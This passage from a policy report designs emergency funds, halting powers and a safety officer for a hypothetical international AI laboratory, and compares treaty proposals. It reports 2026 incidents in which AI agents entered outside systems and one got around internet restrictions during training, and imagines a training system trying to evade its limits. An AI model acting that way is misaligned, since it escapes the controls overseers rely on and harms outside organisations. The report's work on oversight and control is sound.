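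The draft treaty names no director. One or more companies would develop the AI under contract, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. It is unclear whether one government could use the switches without the others. Forethought describes the plan as a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a much more powerful laboratory. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and member states would ban such work elsewhere. It would abort training if a system showed signs of dangerous abilities. If researchers could not prove a system safe, the laboratory would stop building until they had new evidence, however long that took. The proposal does not specify who would order these halts, and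 it sets no rules for the budget or emergency money.

MAGIC's computers would be isolated from the internet, a precaution also included in *Taking control* (2023), another proposal for the same consortium. Isolation would make it harder for an agent to reach outside systems, and so make some of the emergencies of 2026 less likely.

The most explicit emergency powers appear in a plan to stop AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, contains a draft treaty. The treaty would ban the largest training runs and create a body to check that countries comply. A joint AI project might follow once the ban had served its purpose.

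This body's Director-General would answer to a council initially made up of the United States and China. If waiting posed a security risk, the Director-General could change the limits on AI training immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. The body could also order training it monitors to pause for as long as it thought necessary, though either government could veto the order.

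Under MIRI's plan, the council's members would pay dues and adopt the regular budget by consensus, and the article that sets up the body gives the Director-General no reserve. The Director-General could probably stop training without one, because the companies that had to stop would bear most of the cost. If the director of a joint laboratory stopped training, the laboratory itself would bear the cost of its idle computers.

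### Does a joint AI laboratory exist yet?

Public reports show no joint laboratory of this kind as of early December 2026. The European Union has come closest in name. In February 2025 European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe wanted to replicate CERN's success in AI. Her plan was for very large data centres, and a Commission spokeswoman called the comparison with CERN symbolic, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*. The Science|Business opinion article *The European Commission is playing with words* argued that Europe needs an actual research centre.

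The Centre for Future Generations, which published the plan by Petropoulos and colleagues, sees more promise in RAISE, an EU scheme for AI in science. It thinks RAISE could become the research hub of a "CERN for AI" if the EU designs it well. CERN itself is working with the French company Mistral AI on a much narrower project, a model trained on particle collisions, and the partners have not published a budget, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*.

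Elsewhere, governments have mostly made joint statements. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). In October the United States and 16 other countries endorsed an initiative to use AI in science and give researchers more access to computing (IANS, *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push*, 2026).

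Seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, also promised to plan ways of interrupting their models at a meeting that President Macron of France convened on 9 November, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Euronews' *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI* (2026), published on 1 December, reports the most recent appeal.

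An oversight body seems more likely than a joint laboratory in the near future. It would need less money in a crisis because it would not own the computers it ordered others to switch off.

### What AI companies did in 2026

Two leading American AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their agents had entered outside systems. OpenAI paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).

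OpenAI's next pause was much wider. In September an agent got around internet restrictions during training, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). This time OpenAI said it would also pause evaluation of its most capable models and work in which those models use other software. It set no date for resuming and said it would first need to be confident in additional safeguards.

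Anthropic halted outside evaluations of how well its models could attack computer systems and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also moved about 150 engineers from their usual work.

Both companies could do this without asking a government, because their managers control the computers and staff. They can also pay unexpected bills from revenue or investors' money. The director of a joint laboratory would have a budget that member states had approved for particular purposes, and might have less control over the people doing the work. Which of these steps the director could copy depends partly on how much each one costs and whether that means a new bill, staff time or idle computers.

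### New bills

After a similar incident, a joint laboratory would probably need outside investigators, because member states might not trust an investigation by the managers whose safeguards had failed. The research groups METR and Redwood published their own reports on one of the OpenAI incidents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The laboratory would also have to repair its security and might want to help the organisations its agents had harmed.

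Suppose the laboratory hires 30 investigators for 30 days at US$4,000 a day each, which comes to US$3.6 million. It also spends US$5 million on emergency security work and gives three affected organisations US$2 million each to repair their systems. The total is US$14.6 million.

All of these prices are guesses, and the cost of helping victims is the hardest to estimate. An agent that copied a few files might cause very little damage, while one that disabled a hospital's computers could cost more than the rest of the response. The laboratory might also face claims for compensation. Its member states could protect it from lawsuits, as governments often do for international organisations, but then the victims would depend on its willingness to pay.

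The laboratory might have trouble hiring specialists even if it had the money. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, added only 21 staff in 2023, according to an audit that Petropoulos and colleagues cite. It blamed a small administrative team and the difficulty of finding rare experts. A joint laboratory could avoid some of this delay by agreeing terms with investigators before an incident, including how to vet anyone who would see its secret systems.

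### Diverted staff

If the director moves engineers from research to security, the laboratory already pays their salaries, but it loses the research they would otherwise have done. If 150 engineers cost US$500,000 a year each, including salaries and benefits, two weeks of their time is worth about US$2.9 million and six months is worth US$37.5 million. By six months, the delay to their research might matter more than the salaries.

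Moving staff takes authority more than money, and a director might not have that authority. In the laboratory that Petropoulos and colleagues proposed, the director could reassign in-house teams fairly easily, but some of the research would take place at universities and companies. Under the Forethought plan, most of the engineers would work for a contractor, which could refuse a director's request for 150 engineers, or charge extra, unless the contract already covered emergencies.

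### Idle computers

Stopping training leaves expensive chips unused. Suppose that a laboratory has 100,000 chips, that they would all have been running day and night, and that using one for an hour is worth US$2, roughly what it might cost to rent. The value of a day's use is

100,000 chips × 24 hours × US$2 = US$4.8 million

A 14-day halt therefore loses US$67.2 million of chip use, or about US$54 million if only 80% of the chips would have been busy.

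The laboratory does not receive a bill for this amount, because it has already bought the chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common type, cost about US$500,000 in 2025, so 100,000 would cost about US$3.1 billion. Petropoulos and colleagues give the average life of an AI chip as four years, so 14 days is about 1% of its life, or about US$30 million of the purchase price. The rental figure is higher partly because rent also covers electricity, buildings and the owner's profit. Both figures value the same loss, so the director should not add them together.

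Under the assumptions used here, the crisis costs about US$85 million, made up of US$67.2 million in unused computing, US$2.9 million in staff time and US$14.6 million in new bills. The director needs additional cash only for the new bills, about 17% of the total. A fund that covered the full US$85 million would mostly compensate the laboratory for lost time, which more cash cannot recover.

Shutting down chips could reduce the laboratory's income, because Petropoulos and colleagues expect it to rent out spare computing capacity. If it rented out 10% of the 100,000 chips and had to shut those down too, it would lose US$6.7 million in income over 14 days, and customers might also want refunds. If only the laboratory's own training were unsafe, it could rent out more chips during the halt and recover part of the loss, but that would be unwise if an agent had compromised the data centre.

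A contractor might also charge for days when its work is halted. If a company were developing the AI for member states, its contract might pay it US$1 million for each day they ordered it to stop. A 14-day halt would then add US$14 million, nearly doubling the new bills in the example.

The length of the halt matters more than any of these details. OpenAI's August pause had a fixed length, but its September pause had no end date, and MAGIC's rules would allow a halt to last for years. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for a year would mean forgoing about US$1.75 billion at the same price. By then a contingency fund would not be enough, because the member states would have to decide whether to keep the chips.

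### What needs money and what needs authority

| Step | New bill? | What the director would need |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a training run | Usually not, unless a contractor charges for waiting | Authority to give the order |
| Move engineers to security work | Not for the laboratory's own staff | Control over staff, or a clause in the contractor's agreement |
| Bring in outside investigators | Usually | Cash, and permission to show them secret systems |
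| Replace unsafe equipment or software | Yes | Cash |
| Help organisations outside the laboratory | Yes | Cash, and permission to spend it on outsiders |

Stopping the AI system is the most urgent step, and it usually needs no extra money. The director does need the authority to stop training, because otherwise the damage could continue while the director spent a large emergency budget on investigating it. A director with that authority could stop the cause and then ask member states to pay for the repairs, even without an emergency budget.

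Formal authority to halt work may not be enough, because governments that have spent billions of euros on a laboratory will want results. The pressure to continue would be strongest if rival companies could keep working during the halt, as they could under the European plan. Money would do little to help a director who feared falling behind. Hausenloy and colleagues would remove much of that pressure by banning rivals, but their laboratory would then be the only place where a serious mistake could halt the whole field.

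Money could make a difference when stopping creates a bill that the director cannot pay. In the example with the contractor, a director with no spare cash might wait another day or two, hoping the problem was minor, because each day of stopping would cost US$1 million. ITER used its reserve fund to deal with a similar problem, paying for design changes that some members would otherwise have resisted. The member states of an AI laboratory could also remove the charge by writing a free emergency halt into the contract, although the company would probably ask for a higher price.

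A director would most clearly need both cash and permission when helping outsiders. A budget for AI research might not cover repairs to a company's computers in a non-member country, so the director might have to ask before spending it that way, even with money left. The victims would have had no say in the laboratory's work, and they might be less willing than its members to wait for a board to meet.

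## Would a pre-funded discretionary budget work for an AI laboratory's director?

A contingency fund would give the director of a joint AI laboratory cash and permission at the same moment. The argument for such a fund has four parts:

1. Some crises get worse while the laboratory waits for money.
2. Member states take time to vote. In 2026 the Pandemic Fund's board needed 12 days just to activate its emergency procedure.
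3. Members can instead vote once, beforehand, on a whole class of emergencies, so the director does not have to wait for them when one happens.
4. The fund holds a fixed sum, so members cannot lose more than the balance however badly the director spends it.

Keeping money ready for a faster response is fairly cheap. If the fund holds US$40 million that the laboratory could otherwise invest at 4%, it costs US$1.6 million a year. Suppose the laboratory has halted training in a crisis, its contractor charges US$1 million for each idle day, and the fund lets investigators start 12 days sooner, so that training also resumes 12 days sooner. The fund then saves US$12 million, which covers its cost if such a crisis happens at least once every seven and a half years.

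Those figures assume that a lack of money delays the investigation, which is the weakest part of the argument. Late detection delayed the Ebola response in 2026, and a laboratory can usually stop a dangerous system without paying anyone. Investigators might also start work on credit for a customer backed by several governments, and the fund would then save much less than 12 days.

A fixed sum limits how much money members of an AI laboratory could lose, but not their other possible losses.

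### Acts that cost almost nothing

Releasing a model to the public might cost only a few thousand dollars, because it only requires uploading the files, and nobody can take the model back once other people have copied it. A US$40 million spending ceiling doesn't prevent this, or stop a director from giving an agent internet access or restarting a halted training run. Relief agencies rarely have this problem, because a WHO manager who releases US$50,000 can do roughly US$50,000 worth of good or harm.

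Supporters of a fund can reply that members would need separate rules for these decisions anyway. Forethought's draft treaty already has a rule for releasing a model, and a fund that only pays bills would not change it.

The reply works if the fund's rules are narrow. Suppose they let the director pay for "any measure needed to respond to an emergency", and attackers start using AI to break into hospitals. The director might publish the laboratory's best model so that hospitals could find their own weaknesses first, and call that an emergency measure. The rules should therefore state that access to the fund does not authorize the director to release a model, restart training or give a system wider access.

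The list of permitted uses matters more than the spending ceiling. A director could connect an isolated data centre to the internet for perhaps US$200,000, and members might regard that as far more dangerous than wasting US$10 million.

### Paying for the laboratory's own mistakes

The director of an AI laboratory may have approved the training run that went wrong, and would then be using the fund to deal with his or her own failure. WHO's Director-General is not in that position when releasing money after an earthquake.

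A director in that position could choose investigators who want more work from the laboratory, or pay victims on condition that they keep quiet. The director might also avoid using the fund, because the board would then learn that something had happened. ITER's reserve fund is the closest precedent, but the national bodies that supplied ITER's parts already knew about the problems it was used to fix, so the Director-General had little chance to hide one.

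Requiring prior approval could make concealment more likely. A director who has to explain a failure to nine governments before hiring anyone has a strong reason to wait and hope that the problem is minor. With a fund, the director could hire investigators immediately and explain afterwards. This seems the best argument for a fund in a laboratory, but it depends on the director giving that explanation. Members should therefore be notified automatically when a payment is made, as they are by CERF's emails. Somebody other than the director should also be able to release money from the fund, and the investigators should report to the board.

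Managers might also take more risks if a fund pays for the consequences, but the fund would pay only a small part of them. In the example of the US$85 million crisis, about US$70 million of the cost was idle computers and diverted staff, and the laboratory would still bear all of that.

### Money that frees other money

Suppose the laboratory spends US$40 million a year on security. After members create the fund, managers cut security spending to US$30 million because they expect the fund to cover urgent repairs, and they spend the other US$10 million on training models. An auditor who looked only at the fund could find every payment proper, but the members would have paid for faster development and weaker security.

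WHO bars its fund from covering the ongoing costs of its emergency programme. A laboratory could adopt the same rule to stop managers from charging regular security work to the fund, but managers could still cut the regular budget.

The effect on the pace of development would be small. If managers somehow freed the full US$40 million, it would buy 20 million chip-hours at US$2 each, which a laboratory with 100,000 chips would use in just over eight days. The harm to security could be much larger, since the cut in this example removes a quarter of the security budget. Members should therefore watch that budget at least as closely as the fund, and could require a vote before any cut to it.

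Managers could also relabel ordinary spending, for example by calling a planned upgrade an "urgent repair" after a minor incident. UNHCR's reserve can pay for unexpected cost increases in existing work, and a laboratory would be wise not to copy that rule.

### When the largest member stops paying

WHO's fund lost several of its largest donors after 2022, and a joint laboratory might depend even more heavily on one government. Under Forethought's plan, the United States would hold a majority of the votes and probably pay a large share of the costs. If it disliked an investigation's findings, it could decline to refill the fund. A director who expected this might avoid hiring the investigators most likely to displease the US government.

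A member that pays half of the laboratory's budget can already leave the whole laboratory short of money by withholding its contribution, so the fund gives it little extra power. The fund would also keep the money that members had already paid in. If a crisis costs US$14.6 million in new bills, a full fund of US$40 million would cover two of them after contributions stop.

The founders of a laboratory could avoid WHO's dependence on gifts by writing the rule for refilling the fund into the founding agreement, before any member has a grievance. Members can still pay their dues late, so the fund should have first claim on the dues that do arrive.

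### Could the director just move money?

The laboratory may not need a fund. Suppose it has a budget of US$2 billion a year, including US$400 million for research and US$300 million for security. If members adopted the International Maritime Organization's rule that the head may move up to 10% of the smaller line, the director could move US$30 million at once, about twice the new bills in the example. No cash would sit idle, and nobody would have to refill a fund. Unlike most of WHO's donors, the laboratory's members might also give their money for general use.

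This is a strong objection, but the budget may have very little uncommitted money left late in the year. If the laboratory has committed US$1.9 billion to chips, electricity and salaries and spends the other US$100 million evenly over the year, only about US$8 million is left on 1 December. The research budget line also might not cover help for outsiders.

Moving money also takes it from a colleague's project. A director who has to cancel research to pay for an investigation has one more reason to delay the investigation.

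Members could solve these problems by letting the director spend on outsiders and by keeping some money uncommitted until December, but the budget would then be a contingency fund under another name. The separate account would add little more than an audit trail.

Governments may be unwilling to grant such broad powers over a technology with military uses. The International Atomic Energy Agency's members do not give its head this freedom. Cautious governments might more readily accept a small fund with a list of permitted uses.

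### Reserving computing time

In a crisis the laboratory might need computers as well as money, for example to test a new safeguard or search months of records for signs of what an agent did. The director could reserve computing time as a fund reserves cash, but unused computing time, unlike cash, can't be saved for later. A sensible reserve therefore lets other people use the chips and gives the director the right to interrupt them.

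Directors of US Department of Energy supercomputing centres already control a share of the time on their machines. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility gives 60% of the time on its Frontier supercomputer to INCITE, a yearly competition open to researchers in any field, and 30% to the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge, which serves the department's priorities. The remaining 10% is for the director's discretionary programme, which used 10.1% of Frontier's time in 2024.

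The split is common and fairly stable. *Aurora Experiences and ALCF Update* (Martin, 2025) gives the same percentages for Argonne National Laboratory, which describes its director's share as for "project prep and immediate needs". The newest calls for proposals allow the same arrangement. INCITE's *Call for Proposals* offers up to 60% of the time on Frontier and Argonne's Aurora in 2027, and *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (insideHPC, 2025) gives a range of 10% to 30% for ALCC. The director of NCAR, the American centre for atmospheric research, controls a smaller reserve of about 5% of the time that NCAR sets aside for its own researchers.

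The facility ran a speed test on 9,604 of Frontier's nodes, the separate computers that make up the machine. If that many ran all year, the director's tenth would be about 8.4 million node-hours. The average discretionary award in 2024 was roughly 28,800 node-hours, equal to three hours on all of those nodes, and the largest awards reached 500,000 or more.

The directors do not hold this time mainly for emergencies. OLCF's goals for it are to prepare researchers for the big competitions, bring in new kinds of users and support research partnerships. NERSC's *Allocations Overview and Eligibility* states that the director's 10% at that centre, also one of the department's, supports "strategic, innovative, and challenging research". The Department of Energy's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC)* page lists national emergencies among ALCC's purposes, but the department runs that programme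 itself. The precedent shows that a government will trust a director with a tenth of the time on a very expensive machine, but it is little evidence of how directors behave in a crisis.

On 1 November 2026 and 1 March 2027, ALCC will take back part of projects' unused hours and give them to other projects. NERSC also reclaims unused time from its ordinary projects, but its *Allocation Reductions* exempts projects in the director's reserve.

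### What happened in March 2020

The closest precedent for computing in a crisis is the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium. IBM, the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the White House science office set it up in about a week (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022, *The Covid-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium*). IBM took the idea to the White House on 17 March 2020, and the president announced the consortium on 22 March. A researcher submitted the first proposal on 24 March, and the first project started two days later.

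Members offered their computers for free and signed no formal agreements. They accepted a simple statement that each took part at its own risk and without liability to the others. The organisers borrowed a system that the National Science Foundation already used for nearly 2,000 requests a year. Scientists reviewed each proposal, a committee of computer owners matched it to a machine, and the owner usually gave the researchers access within a day or two.

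The consortium began with more than 300 petaflops of computing power (one petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second). Within months it had 43 members and over 600 petaflops. PRACE, a partnership of European supercomputing centres, opened its own fast-track scheme, which it had planned long before the pandemic, according to Medical Xpress (2021).

Fast access did not guarantee useful results. The consortium supported more than 115 projects, including drug searches that put two compounds into clinical trials, but its organisers called its direct effect on the course of the pandemic "mixed". Projects closest to patient care did worst, which the organisers blamed on limits on patient data, weak links with front-line medical teams, and researchers' lesser experience with supercomputers. The organisers also had no common accounting system, so they lacked good data on how much computing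 the projects used.

The White House National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) acknowledged that quickly diverting computers to COVID-19 research had delayed other work. It proposed a permanent reserve in which a programme office would write the conditions for starting and stopping its use, and a separate federal body would approve each activation. Computer owners would install about 20% more capacity than they needed. Researchers would use the extra capacity in normal times, and all participants would rehearse at least once a year.

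The United States has been slow to build a National Strategic Computing Reserve. *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) reports that officials rehearsed two imaginary crises on 21 August 2024. In early 2026 NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, still described a pilot office whose task was to "envision a pathway" to rapid access. The 2020 consortium took a week to set up because a pandemic had just begun and the computers' owners volunteered.

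The director of a joint laboratory would not have to persuade volunteers to provide computers, because the laboratory would own its computers or control them by contract. If training were halted, the laboratory would probably have more chips than it needed. A reserve would be useful mainly if training continued or if a break-in made the main data centre unsafe. The reserved chips should be at a separate site so that they could still be used after a break-in.

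A 10% share of the laboratory's computing would be far too large. With 100,000 chips, that share would be 87.6 million chip-hours a year, worth about US$175 million at US$2 an hour, or more than four times the US$40 million fund. The director could also use it to train new models. Limiting the director's cash would achieve little if he or she had that much computing to use at will.

### A design for a laboratory that spends US$2 billion a year

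The design in the table is for a laboratory with 100,000 chips and an annual budget of US$2 billion. The last column shows which rules existing funds use and which are guesses. An existing rule is evidence that officials can run a fund that way, but not necessarily that the rule prevents waste or harm.

| Part | Rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Size | US$40 million, or 2% of the yearly budget | Conjecture. WHO's target for its fund is about 5% of its average yearly budget |
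| Permitted uses | Outside investigators, urgent security work, help for outsiders, a contractor's charges for waiting | Existing funds list their uses. These particular uses are conjecture |
| Banned uses | Training, planned purchases, regular salaries, payments in return for silence | WHO bans ongoing programme costs. The rest is conjecture |
| Up to US$1 million per incident | The director or the safety officer, alone and at once | Small first releases come from WHO and the Red Cross. The safety officer's power is conjecture |
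| Up to US$10 million per incident | The director and the safety officer together | The World Food Programme has used a second signature from outside the agency. The amount is conjecture |
| Up to US$25 million per incident | The same two people, if none of three chosen board members objects within 72 hours | The Pandemic Fund approves some changes this way, but allows a week |
| Above US$25 million | A vote of the full board | The UN Secretary-General faces a similar rule |
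| Time limit | No new commitments after 30 days unless the board agrees; all spending ends after 90 days | WHO pays for three months. The 30-day rule comes from a draft treaty that nobody has tested |
| Reports | Notice to all members within 24 hours, accounts after 14 days, full report 60 days after spending ends | Existing funds require notices or reports. These deadlines are conjecture |
| Refilling | Unspent money returns; half of the rest comes from the research budget and half from extra dues | WHO and CERF recover unspent money. The split is conjecture |
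| Computing | Up to 2,000 chips at a separate site for 30 days, for testing and investigation only | Discretionary computing time exists. Its use in an AI emergency is conjecture |

The most important untested part is the safety officer, whom the board would appoint and the director could not dismiss. If the laboratory's records showed that one of its agents had entered an outside system without permission, the officer would have to release the first US$1 million whether or not the director agreed. This trigger is fixed, and the sum is small enough that the fund could survive a few mistaken releases.

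The ceilings apply to the total released for one incident, including related events over the following year. The safety officer would decide whether a later event was a new incident, because a director who made that decision could spend more than members intended.

If reports were late, the limit on what the director could release alone would fall from US$1 million to US$250,000 until the board received them. This copies a penalty used by the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation, which is too new for anyone to judge whether it works.

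The refilling rule charges half the cost to research even when the laboratory did nothing wrong. Charging research only for incidents the laboratory caused might be fairer, but it would give the director a motive to influence the investigators' findings on the cause.

### A security breach

Suppose engineers discover on 1 March that intruders have been in the laboratory's network for a week and have used it to break into the networks of three outside companies. The director releases US$1 million that day. Investigators who agreed terms and passed security checks months earlier start work that evening, and every member state receives a notice.

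On 2 March the safety officer signs a second release, which brings the total to US$8.6 million. That total covers US$3.6 million for investigators and US$5 million for urgent security work. The main data centre may still be unsafe, so the investigators use the 2,000 reserved chips to search its records. If they use the chips for the full 30 days, the computing time is worth about US$2.9 million.

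On 6 March the director asks for US$6 million to help the three companies. This would bring the total to US$14.6 million, so three board members have until 9 March to object. One might well object, for instance because one company belongs to a rival of the member's government. The request would then go to the full board, and the company would wait. The design protects victims least here, because governments that fund the laboratory are unlikely to give up all say over who receives their money.

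If nobody objects, the fund has US$25.4 million left. The laboratory's research budget and the members' extra dues then contribute US$7.3 million each to refill it.

With the Pandemic Fund's 12-day wait, the investigators would have started on 13 March, and the intruders might have kept their access until then. But if the intruders had already copied the laboratory's most capable model, releasing the money on 1 March would not get it back. The safety officer may also have approved the security system that failed, so the investigators report to the board and not to either person who signed for their fees.

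### A halted training run

In June, a system in training tries to get around its restrictions, and the director orders a halt. The halt's only cost is the US$1 million a contractor charges for each day it has to wait. Outside specialists cost another US$2 million.

| Total released | Who has agreed | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| US$10 million | Director and safety officer | Eight days of halt |
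| US$25 million | The same two, with no objection from three board members | 23 days of halt |
| More than US$25 million | Full board | As long as the board chooses |

The director must ask the three board members by day 5 in order to get their answer by day 8. The full board must decide by day 23. A laboratory that copied Intelsat's 60-day voting rule would run out of time.

The fund lets the director stop the system for up to three weeks without worrying about the bill. A longer halt is a decision about the laboratory's future, and member states should make it. Some halts will be open-ended, as OpenAI's was in September 2026.

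If the system is still unsafe when the money runs out on day 23, the contractor's bill would put pressure on the board to restart. To prevent this, the founding agreement should make the safety officer's consent a condition of restarting, whatever the fund's balance. If the contract allowed a free emergency halt, the fund would only have to cover the specialists.

The investigators do not need the reserved computers in this case, because the halt leaves up to 100,000 chips idle. They can use some of those chips as long as the system under investigation cannot reach them.

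### A false alarm

One night, monitoring software reports that an AI agent has contacted an unknown outside computer. The condition for an automatic release appears to be met, so the safety officer releases US$1 million before the director replies. Ten investigators work for three days at US$4,000 a day each and find that the computer belongs to the laboratory and that an engineer had forgotten to register it.

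The investigation costs US$120,000, and the other US$880,000 returns to the fund. One such alarm a month would cost US$1.44 million a year, or 3.6% of the fund, which the members can afford. They should avoid criticising the officer for raising the alarm, because an officer who expects criticism will wait for more evidence next time.

A false alarm is expensive if the director also halts the main training run. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for three days would cost US$14.4 million, and a contractor might charge another US$3 million. The fund could pay the contractor, but the laboratory would still bear the cost of the lost training time. A director who had already stopped the run for two false alarms would probably hesitate the third time, even if the fund were full.
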